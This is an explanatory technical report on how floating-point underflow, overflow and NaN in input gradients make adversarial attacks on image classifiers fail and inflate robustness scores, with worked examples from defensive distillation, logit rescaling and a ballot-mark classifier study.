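# Checking attack gradients for NaN, vanishing and exploding values before trusting a robustness test

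## What does an attack need from a gradient, and how can the arithmetic fail it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker makes the classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels by an amount that a person would hardly notice. Researchers measure how well a model resists such changes by attacking it themselves, usually with the gradient. The gradient is a list with one slope per pixel value, which shows how the model's error would change if that value rose slightly. Computers calculate these slopes with numbers of limited size and precision. If the slopes come out as zero, infinity or NaN (not a number), the attack can fail and a fragile model can get a high robustness score.

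An evaluator first fixes how much the attack may change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered input as a valid adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the natural input is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is often the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, is also common. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

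Ideally, one would then report the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that checking every perturbation is in general computationally intractable. Evaluators therefore run an attack and measure robust accuracy, which below means the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

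### One step of the attack, and three ways to scale it

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It searches the allowed perturbations for one that makes the model's loss as high as possible. The loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, so a high loss means that the model has little confidence in the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this step:

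$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current version of the image, $y$ its true label and $L$ the loss. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign function turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, and the step size α sets how far each pixel value moves. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, four steps in the same direction take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget.

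This version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so entries that are far too large or far too small don't change the step as long as their signs are right. Mądry and colleagues say they chose this version because it makes the step size simpler to set. The drawback is that an entry containing only rounding error moves its pixel as far as an entry that matters.

Other versions keep more of the gradient. For attacks with an ℓ2 budget, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives a normalised step, which divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm before multiplying by the step size. This keeps the gradient's direction, including the relative sizes of its entries, but discards its length. The general form of PGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) adds α times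 the raw gradient, without taking its sign or dividing by its norm.

If a model's input gradient shrinks by a factor of a billion but keeps its direction, the sign step and the normalised step do not change in exact arithmetic, while the raw step shrinks by the same factor. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* gives an example in which one raw step produces a difference too faint for the attack to succeed. It explains that the gradient reaching the input may be very small, then switches to a normalised step.

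### What a failed attack leaves open

Nobody needs to trust an attack that succeeds, because anyone can check that the altered image is a valid input within the budget and that the model mislabels it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with paraphrases that fool text models, calls such an input a witness and treats it as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability. When an attack fails, either the budget contains no adversarial example, or it contains one that the search missed.

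It follows that robust accuracy can err in only one direction. Every image that the attack breaks really does have an adversarial example, so the attack never removes a robust image from the count. Some images with adversarial examples may survive, though, and these inflate it. Hence

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under any given attack.}$$

The inequality holds for bad attacks as well as good ones. Even an attack that returns every image unchanged satisfies it, and the resulting "robust accuracy" is the model's ordinary accuracy.

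Mądry and colleagues attacked the same network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with increasingly thorough searches, which tightened the upper bound on its robust accuracy. A single gradient step left 95.6% accuracy, PGD with 40 steps left 93.2%, and PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts from random points left 89.3%. If an attack on another model leaves 500 of 1,000 images correctly classified, the reported robust accuracy is 50%. But if the gradient was exactly zero throughout the attack on 150 of those 500, the gradient search never tested those 150 images, and it may also have missed adversarial examples for the other 350.

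Past evaluations give good reason to suspect the search when an attack fails. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with tailored attacks. In separate work, Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail only because someone applied them with a correctable error. Neither work reports how many of these errors were numerical, and many had other causes. For example, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had already fooled the model.

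A search can also stall when nothing is wrong with the gradient. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step size often jumps back and forth between the same few points on the edge of the budget. In the cycles that they inspected closely, every entry of the gradient was nonzero. Their version of PGD stops when it detects a repeated point, since the attack would only repeat itself from there. Stopping early doesn't change what PGD would have found. However, an image with a zero gradient also drops out after two steps, because the second step lands where the first one did, and it is then counted with the images that PGD searched properly.

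A failed attack can still provide some evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that much better maxima are hard to reach by following gradients, though they granted that isolated ones could exist. Clustering alone would prove little, since an attack with a vanished gradient could also finish every run at nearly the same loss. But in their runs the loss climbed steadily before levelling off, which supports their reading because it shows that following the gradient did increase the loss.

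A certificate proves, without relying on any attack, that no adversarial example exists within some radius of an image. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes certified accuracy as a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and accuracy under attack as an upper bound. The gap between them can be wide because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a loose certificate may fail to prove robustness that is really there. Rounding can also invalidate a certificate by making the computed radius slightly larger than the true one. To exploit this, the attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) moves an image towards the decision boundary up to the computed radius, then tries neighbouring floating-point values of the perturbation to look for one that changes the label while still counting as inside the radius.

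### Gradient masking and its varieties

Gradient masking is the general term for model gradients that do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking may stop the attack without reducing the space of adversarial perturbations.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone designed a defence. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on the effect, and broke six of those completely and one partially. They distinguished three kinds:

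- Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. The defence may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels, or it may be numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients depend on randomness at test time, for instance when the defence randomly rescales each image before classifying it. A gradient from a single random draw can then be a poor guide to the average behaviour.
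- Vanishing or exploding gradients often arise when a defence runs a network many times over, feeding each output into the next run. The whole then behaves like an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks or grows until an attack cannot use it.

From here on, this report covers vanishing and exploding gradients and numerical instability in general. This grouping differs slightly from that of Athalye and colleagues, who class instability as a form of shattered gradients. The right repair depends on how a gradient entry became zero or NaN, but different causes can produce the same symptom.

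These problems can arise unintentionally. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found masked gradients in some models they had trained with differential privacy. This technique clips the training gradients and adds noise to them to protect personal data, not to defend against adversarial examples.

### The numbers that a computer can store

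Deep-learning software mostly computes with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Single precision, a common default, uses 32 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the binary digits after the leading 1. The exponent sets the range. The largest finite value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the smallest positive value with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸.

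The digits determine the spacing between representable numbers, which grows as the numbers get larger. In single precision, the next representable number above 1 is about 1.00000012, while the gap near 1,000 is about 0.00006. A value between two neighbours rounds to the nearer one, so 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015. Rounding can also erase a small addition. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

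Below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the format uses subnormal numbers, which have fewer digits of precision but reach closer to zero. They are multiples of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so 10⁻⁴⁴ is stored as about 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵, an error of 2%. Some processors replace subnormals with zero for speed. Below about half of the smallest subnormal, every result rounds to zero, which is called underflow. For example, 10⁻³⁰ times 10⁻²⁰ should be 10⁻⁵⁰, but the computer returns 0.

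Underflow matters for attacks because backpropagation computes the input gradient by multiplying derivatives layer by layer, from the loss back to the pixels, and a product of small numbers soon becomes too small for the number format to represent. The gradient can then be stored as exactly zero even though its true value is nonzero. Croce and Hein describe this happening with the cross-entropy loss when a classifier is almost certain of its answer.

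At the other end, 10³⁰ times 10²⁰ exceeds the largest finite value, so the result overflows to a special value, infinity. Some arithmetic with infinity has a sensible answer, such as 5 divided by infinity, which is 0. Operations with no sensible answer, such as infinity minus infinity or zero divided by zero, give NaN, "not a number". Adding anything to a NaN, or multiplying anything by one, gives NaN again.

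These rules change the comparison between the three steps, because the computer has to calculate the norm before dividing by it. The table shows a worked example rather than an experiment. It uses a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, all near 0.6, and assumes that every gradient entry has the same size. The step size is 0.01, and the norm comes from a plain sum of squares in single precision.

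| Size of each gradient entry | Sign step moves each pixel value by | Normalised step moves it by | Raw step moves it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 0.00018 | nothing: 10⁻¹⁴ disappears in rounding |
| 10⁻²⁵ | 0.01 | infinity: the squares underflow, so the norm is 0 | nothing |
| exactly 0 | nothing | NaN: zero divided by zero | nothing |
| 10²⁵ | 0.01 | nothing: the squares overflow, so the norm is infinity | 10²³, which the projection cuts back to the edge of the budget |

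The sign step is the most reliable of the three and fails only when the gradient entry is zero or NaN. In exact arithmetic, the normalised step does not depend on the gradient's length, but in floating point it fails when that length is very large or very small. Every entry of the gradient is still an ordinary finite number when this happens, so an evaluator who inspects only the gradient would miss the failure.

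Programmers often add a small constant, say 10⁻¹², to the norm to protect the division. This removes the infinity in the third row and the NaN in the fourth. With gradient entries of 10⁻²⁵, however, the step is then only about 10⁻¹⁵ per pixel value, and rounding discards it. The attack runs to its last iteration without an error message and returns the image it started with.

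## Why does a confident classifier return a gradient of zero?

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the true class's logit is far above the others, its probability is close to 1, and the cross-entropy loss is close to its minimum of zero. The gradient of the loss is then tiny. An attack could still follow a tiny gradient in exact arithmetic, because its direction would be correct. In floating point, the direction becomes wrong at moderately high confidence, and the whole gradient becomes zero at very high confidence.

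### From the logits back to the pixels

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the true class. The probabilities and the loss are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to a logit $z_i$ has a contribution from each of the two terms of $L$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. So the derivative is $p_i - 1$ for the true class and $p_i$ for every other class. Together, the derivatives are the list of probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a list with 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere, and they always add up to zero. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is the true one, the derivatives are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

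The chain rule carries this back to the input. Each logit has its own list of slopes with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x z_i$, and the input gradient is their weighted sum:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

The last step works because $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the other probabilities. Each term in the final form pushes the pixels so that one wrong class gains on the true class, weighted by that wrong class's probability. If the wrong classes have a total probability of 10⁻¹², the input gradient is about 10⁻¹² times the size of the differences in brackets, which may be ordinary numbers.

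Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, regroup the same sum by ranking the logits. Until the attack succeeds, the leading term is $(1 - p_y)$ times the gradient of the runner-up logit minus the true logit. The attack has to make this difference positive, so they measure the damage from rounding by the term's relative error, which they set to 100% when the term underflows.

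The weight $1 - p_y$ is smallest at the start of an attack, when the model is still confident and correct. A targeted attack instead tries to raise the probability of one chosen wrong class $t$, using the loss $-\log p_t$. By the same derivation, the derivative of this loss with respect to the target logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 when the model is sure of another class. This gradient does not vanish if the code computes the logarithm directly from the logits. If the code stores $p_t$ first, the gradient can still be lost to underflow.

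### Two margins at which the arithmetic fails

Computing $e^{z_i}$ directly would overflow in single precision for any logit above about 88. As Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain, all the standard frameworks therefore subtract the largest logit from every logit first. This does not change the probabilities. When a two-class model is right and its true logit exceeds the other by a margin $m$, the two exponentials become 1 and $e^{-m}$, so

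$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

The addition $1 + e^{-m}$ causes the problem at moderate margins. In single precision (float32), the gap between 1 and the next representable number is 2⁻²³. The sum rounds to exactly 1 when $e^{-m}$ is at most half that gap, or $2^{-24}$, which corresponds to a margin of at least 24 × ln 2, about 16.6. The computer then stores $p_y$ as 1 and the loss as 0, so the true class's derivative, $p_y - 1$, is also 0. The other class's derivative stays nonzero because $e^{-m}$ is near zero, where floating-point values are much closer together. Barron and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse and credit earlier researchers with identifying it. Their example is a three-class model with logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is the true one. The correct derivatives are about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸,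 but standard code returns 0 for the first.

For an attack on two classes, the collapse replaces $p_{\text{other}}(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y)$ with $p_{\text{other}}\nabla_x z_{\text{other}}$. The attack still follows the gradient of the wrong logit, but it no longer subtracts the gradient of the true one. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit at a rate of 0.2 and the true logit at a rate of 0.5. The attack should darken that pixel, but the collapsed gradient includes only the 0.2, so the attack brightens it and widens the margin. The step still goes the right way for pixels that raise the wrong logit and lower the true one, so a collapsed gradient does not necessarily stop an attack. Barron and colleagues studied the collapse's effect on training, and their experiments do not show how much it changes robust accuracy.

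Rounding starts to change the gradient's direction before the gradient becomes zero. At a margin of 10 in float32, it changes the true class's derivative by roughly 0.1%. At a margin of 15, the exact value is −3.06 × 10⁻⁷, but standard code gives about −3.58 × 10⁻⁷, which is 17% too large in magnitude, while the other derivative is still accurate.

At much larger margins, $e^{-m}$ itself becomes too small to store. Every derivative is then zero, so the input gradient is zero and PGD's sign step does not move the image. In float32, this happens at a margin of about 87.3 if the processor replaces subnormal numbers with zero, and at about 104.0 if it keeps them.

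The same reasoning gives the margins for other formats. Float64 is double precision. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps the exponent range of float32 and has fewer digits of precision. The figures below were calculated for this report, not measured, and apply to a two-class softmax computed entirely in the named format. The float64, float32 and bfloat16 values in the third column agree with those Barron and colleagues give.

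| Format | Gap between 1 and the next number | Margin at which the true class's probability rounds to 1 | Margin at which the gradient is zero, subnormals replaced by zero | Margin at which the gradient is zero, subnormals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2⁻⁵² | 36.7 | 708.4 | 745.1 |
| float32 | 2⁻²³ | 16.6 | 87.3 | 104.0 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 7.6 | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁷ | 5.5 | 87.3 | 92.9 |

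In float16 a gradient can go from slightly inaccurate to zero within about two units of margin. In bfloat16, at margins from 5.5 to 87 or more, the gradient is nonzero but lacks its true-class term. An evaluator who counts only zero gradients would miss this error.

Moving to float64 does not always fix a zero gradient either. At a margin of 110, float32 returns zero and float64 returns a nonzero gradient, but the true-class term is still missing because 110 is past 36.7. Barron and colleagues avoid this by computing that term as the negative of the sum of the other terms, without adding $e^{-m}$ to 1. In float32, their version stays accurate until $e^{-m}$ underflows at a margin of about 88.

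These numbers shift a little in real classifiers. With ten classes, the softmax sums nine small exponentials before adding them to the 1, so the true class's probability can stay below 1 up to a logit margin as much as ln 9, or 2.2, higher. The gradient can underflow at a smaller margin, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives by more small numbers on the way to the pixels. Averaging the loss over a batch of 100 images also divides each image's gradient by 100, which lowers the underflow margin by ln 100, or 4.6. In one of Barron and colleagues' training runs, the float32 gradients underflowed at a margin of about 81.

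### Defensive distillation

Margins of 100 or more can result from a training method, and the best-known case is a defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a technique for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Their version keeps both networks the same size and divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, inside the softmax:

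$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high temperature, relabels the training images with its probabilities, and trains a second network on the new labels at the same temperature. The second network is then used at a temperature of 1, which makes its predictions more confident, according to Papernot and McDaniel (2016) in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*.

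To get confident probabilities out of $z_i/T$, a network trained at a high temperature $T$ learns logits about $T$ times as large, and at temperature 1 the softmax receives them undivided. With $T$ = 100, a margin that would have been 10 becomes about 1,000, which is past every threshold in the table. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the mean ℓ1 norm of the logits on MNIST digits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T$ = 100. The 2015 paper did not account for this growth when it argued that a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. It showed that the slopes of the probabilities with respect to the pixels shrink as $T$ grows, but only for fixed values of the logits.

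Papernot and colleagues reported that the defence reduced gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, and they took this as evidence of a smoother model. A factor of 10³⁰ needs only about 69 extra units of margin, the natural logarithm of 10³⁰. They defined robustness as the average size of the smallest input change that alters the predicted label. Resetting the temperature from 100 to 1 cannot affect this quantity, because dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. Training on the softer labels might still have made the network more robust, but testing that required an attack with a working gradient.

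Carlini and Wagner modified an earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues, which changes a few pixels at a time to reach a chosen wrong class. Distillation at $T$ = 100 had cut that attack's success rate to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner made the attack follow the gradient of the probabilities, divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, and 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They admit that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to suit the distilled network.

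Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), explains why several older attacks failed. An attack based on L-BFGS, a general optimisation method, failed because the gradient of the network's output was almost always zero. DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, failed for the same reason. In most cases, the wrong classes' probabilities were so small that they and their gradients rounded to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by $T$ or computing the loss directly from the logits made the L-BFGS attack work again.

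Vanishing gradients did not explain every failure. One version of the pixel-changing attack already used the logits, so its gradients did not vanish, but it still failed. It weights all changes in the logits equally, even changes to a class the network is very unlikely to predict, and larger logits make this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single sign step, failed at first because the gradients were zero. The defence still worked against it when the logits were divided by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. A single step is a weak attack even without the defence. On their undistilled MNIST network, it reached a randomly chosen target class for only 42% of images, even with no fixed limit on the size of the change.

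Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the logits, found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These attacks search for the smallest change that works, so the distance is more informative than the success rate. For randomly chosen target classes, the mean ℓ2 distance on MNIST was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That seems too dismissive for CIFAR-10, where the distance was small on both networks but nearly doubled with distillation.

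Carlini and Wagner's temperature experiment is stronger evidence that the original results came from masking. In the original evaluation on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T$ = 1 to 24% at $T$ = 5 and 0.5% at $T$ = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range of temperatures and again saw the old attack's success drop rapidly. With their improved attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so raising the temperature made the old attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

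*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that attacks simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's can also get past the defence. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Papernot and colleagues extended their method in a follow-up paper to address the numerical instabilities of the first version.

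In 2022 Pintor and colleagues trained their own distilled MNIST classifier and ran four attacks on 100 test images. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy under each attack. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, and DLR is an attack loss built from ratios of logit differences.

| Attack on the distilled network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, as first evaluated | 95% |
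| APGD with cross-entropy | 99% |
| PGD made to use the logits instead of the softmax output | 1% |
| APGD with the DLR loss | 0% |

The input gradient was zero or could not be computed for both cross-entropy attacks. Pintor and colleagues also ran both attacks on ten images with no limit on the size of the change. Both failed on all ten, even though adversarial examples certainly exist when the change is unlimited.

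APGD is usually stronger than plain PGD, but here it surprisingly did worse with the same loss. The way it works may explain this, though nobody has tested this explanation on this model. APGD remembers the point with the highest loss so far, and when progress stalls, it halves its step size and returns to that point. If the computer stores the loss as exactly 0 everywhere, no later point has a higher loss than the first, so APGD keeps returning to its starting point.

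The paper uses two perturbation budgets for MNIST, 0.3 for the original evaluation and 0.5 in its general set-up. If the 95% was measured at 0.3 and the 1% at 0.5, the larger budget may explain part of the drop. The two APGD results are easier to compare because only the loss differs. If their budget was 0.5, the 99% also can't be the true robust accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square, and the classifier can only give that square one label.

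### Dividing the logits by a constant

A model predicts the class with the largest logit. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order, so every image gets the same prediction, apart from near-ties that rounding might merge. The original and rescaled models therefore have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. Only the probabilities change. For example, with logits of 30, 10 and −5, the margin is 20, so float32 stores the first class's probability as exactly 1 and that class's term of the gradient becomes zero. Dividing by 10 gives logits of 3, 1 and −0.5. The first class still wins, but its probability is now about 0.86 and none of the derivatives is close to zero.

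Croce and Hein showed how much measured robustness can depend on the scale of the logits alone. They took a CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019 and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images, using cross-entropy and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They recorded the robust accuracy and, for correctly classified images, the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero. With the original logits, almost every entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. All four versions give every image the same label, so a real difference in robustness cannot explain the change.

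Their results for the same model on the full test set indicate the size of the error. The model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Under APGD with cross-entropy, it still classified 79.67% correctly, which would make it by far the most robust CIFAR-10 model in their comparison at that budget. Accuracy fell to 44.50% when APGD used the DLR loss, which rescaling does not affect, and to 41.16% with a version that aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. Of the 38.5-point gap between 79.67% and 41.16%, about 35 points came from changing the loss and about three from aiming at particular classes.

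Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17% for this model, close to the results of the better attacks. But anyone who re-tested it with ordinary cross-entropy would have concluded that it was almost twice as robust.

The constant also affects how much each wrong class influences the gradient. With more than two classes, dividing the logits makes the wrong classes' probabilities more equal, so the runner-up has less influence. With a very large divisor, all the probabilities approach the same value, and the attack lowers the true logit relative to the average of all the logits rather than relative to the runner-up's. Such a gradient can be a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example even if it contains no zeros.

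## Does this happen to models that have no defence?

Papernot's group and Atzmon's group built their models to resist attack, so evaluators had a reason to be suspicious of the models. An ordinary classifier trained only with cross-entropy can have the same fault. The most detailed counts come from a study of machine-read ballots.

### Reading marks on a ballot

On many US paper ballots, voters fill in a bubble next to a candidate's name, and a scanner classifies each bubble as blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for this task and attacked them to find out whether a dishonest printer could add faint noise that makes a blank bubble count as a vote. They used common architectures, not the software of any real voting machine.

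The images are 40 × 50 pixels. One training set, Gray-B, contains 42,679 greyscale pictures of blank and filled bubbles. Gray-C adds 423,703 "swatches", artificial noise patterns meant to lie close to the boundary between a mark and a blank. The swatches are a crude imitation of the marks voters make with a pen. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026), replaced them with synthetic ticks, crosses and scribbles.

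The 2025 study covers six models that have no defence: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which draws one flat boundary between the classes; SimpleCNN, a small three-layer convolutional network; two deeper convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20; and two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins.

Mahmood and colleagues looked for zero gradients in three of the six models. They ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, on 500 marks and 500 non-marks that the model classified correctly. At each step, they checked whether the largest absolute value in the input gradient was 0.0, which would mean that every entry was zero. The table gives their counts for the first step.

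| Training set | Model | Marks with a zero gradient, of 500 | Non-marks with a zero gradient, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-B | SVM | 0 | 0 |
| Gray-B | SimpleCNN | 500 | 0 |
| Gray-B | ResNet-20 | 500 | 500 |
| Gray-C | SVM | 0 | 0 |
| Gray-C | SimpleCNN | 498 | 0 |
| Gray-C | ResNet-20 | 23 | 156 |

For the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, the attack's gradient was zero on all 1,000 images. Starting from a random point might help, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that zero gradients are so common in these models that they can still occur after the first step.

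SimpleCNN's non-marks passed the zero test, but their gradients were probably inaccurate. On Gray-B, the model gave the wrong class an average probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 48. Float32 loses the true-class term of the gradient once the margin reaches 16.6.

These models may be so confident because widening the margin on a training image lowers the cross-entropy loss even after the classifier gets that image right. If it gets every training image right, multiplying all its logits by 2 lowers the loss on all of them. Telling a blank bubble from a filled one is easy, and the convolutional networks trained on Gray-B got at least 99.9% of those training images right. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would have counteracted this, but Mahmood and colleagues list it as zero for SimpleCNN and ResNet-20. They report no comparison with weight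 decay switched on, so this explanation is plausible but untested for the ballot models.

### Two similar swatches

To find out why some gradients were zero, Mahmood and colleagues compared two similar-looking swatches from the "mark" class. ResNet-20's gradient was zero for swatch A and nonzero for swatch B.

| | Swatch A | Swatch B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "mark" | 49.218 | 18.516 |
| Logit for "non-mark" | −48.582 | −18.059 |
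| Margin | 97.800 | 36.575 |
| Exact probability of "non-mark" | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For swatch A, the two exponentials are 2.37 × 10²¹ and 7.96 × 10⁻²². The small one is lost to rounding when they are added, so the sum is still 2.37 × 10²¹ and the probability of "mark" is stored as exactly 1. Mahmood and colleagues say that the other probability underflows to 0. With probabilities of 1 and 0 and a label of 1 and 0, both derivatives are zero, and so is everything that backpropagation computes from them.

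The second half of this account is incomplete. The ratio of the two exponentials, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, is below the smallest normal float32 number but about 240 times the smallest subnormal. In float32, the gradient becomes zero above a margin of about 87.3 if the processor replaces subnormals with zero, and above about 104.0 if it keeps them. Swatch A's margin is 97.8, so a processor that keeps subnormals would give a nonzero derivative.

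So something else must have produced the zero for swatch A. The processor may have replaced the subnormal with zero. The code may have averaged the loss over a batch, and dividing this value by about 480 or more would round it to zero. Or a later multiplication on the way back to the pixels may have rounded it to zero. Mahmood and colleagues saw the zero at the final softmax layer, which makes a later multiplication less likely, but they don't report the batch size or how the processor treated subnormals.

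They also checked the arithmetic in Octave, a language for numerical computing, which probably doesn't settle the matter. They give swatch B's probability of "mark" as 0.9999999, but in float32 it would be exactly 1, because the margin of 36.6 is far above 16.6. The printed value fits double precision, Octave's default, in which 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ is an ordinary number. This doesn't cast doubt on the zeros in the first table, which Mahmood and colleagues measured during the attack itself, but it does mean that the same model could return a zero gradient for swatch A on one machine and a nonzero gradient on another.

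Swatch B's gradient is also unhealthy. It is nonzero, but in float32 it lacks the true-class term, as do the gradients of SimpleCNN's non-marks.

### What the zeros did to robust accuracy

Mahmood and colleagues then attacked all six models with APGD, using cross-entropy and a version of the DLR loss. The usual DLR loss divides by a difference that involves the third-largest logit. A two-class model has no third logit, so they dropped the division and kept only the difference between the two logits. Each pair of rows below shows one model under both losses, on 1,000 correctly classified images of blank and filled bubbles.

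| Model and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | logit difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | .995 | .921 | .500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | cross-entropy | .168 | .304 | .647 | .647 | .645 | .644 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
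| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 1.000 | .825 | .500 | .498 | .498 | .500 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | logit difference | 1.000 | .824 | .500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | .492 | .020 | 0 | .453 |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | logit difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | .495 | .023 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a filled bubble with a blank one, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. The ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B kept 100% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy loss.

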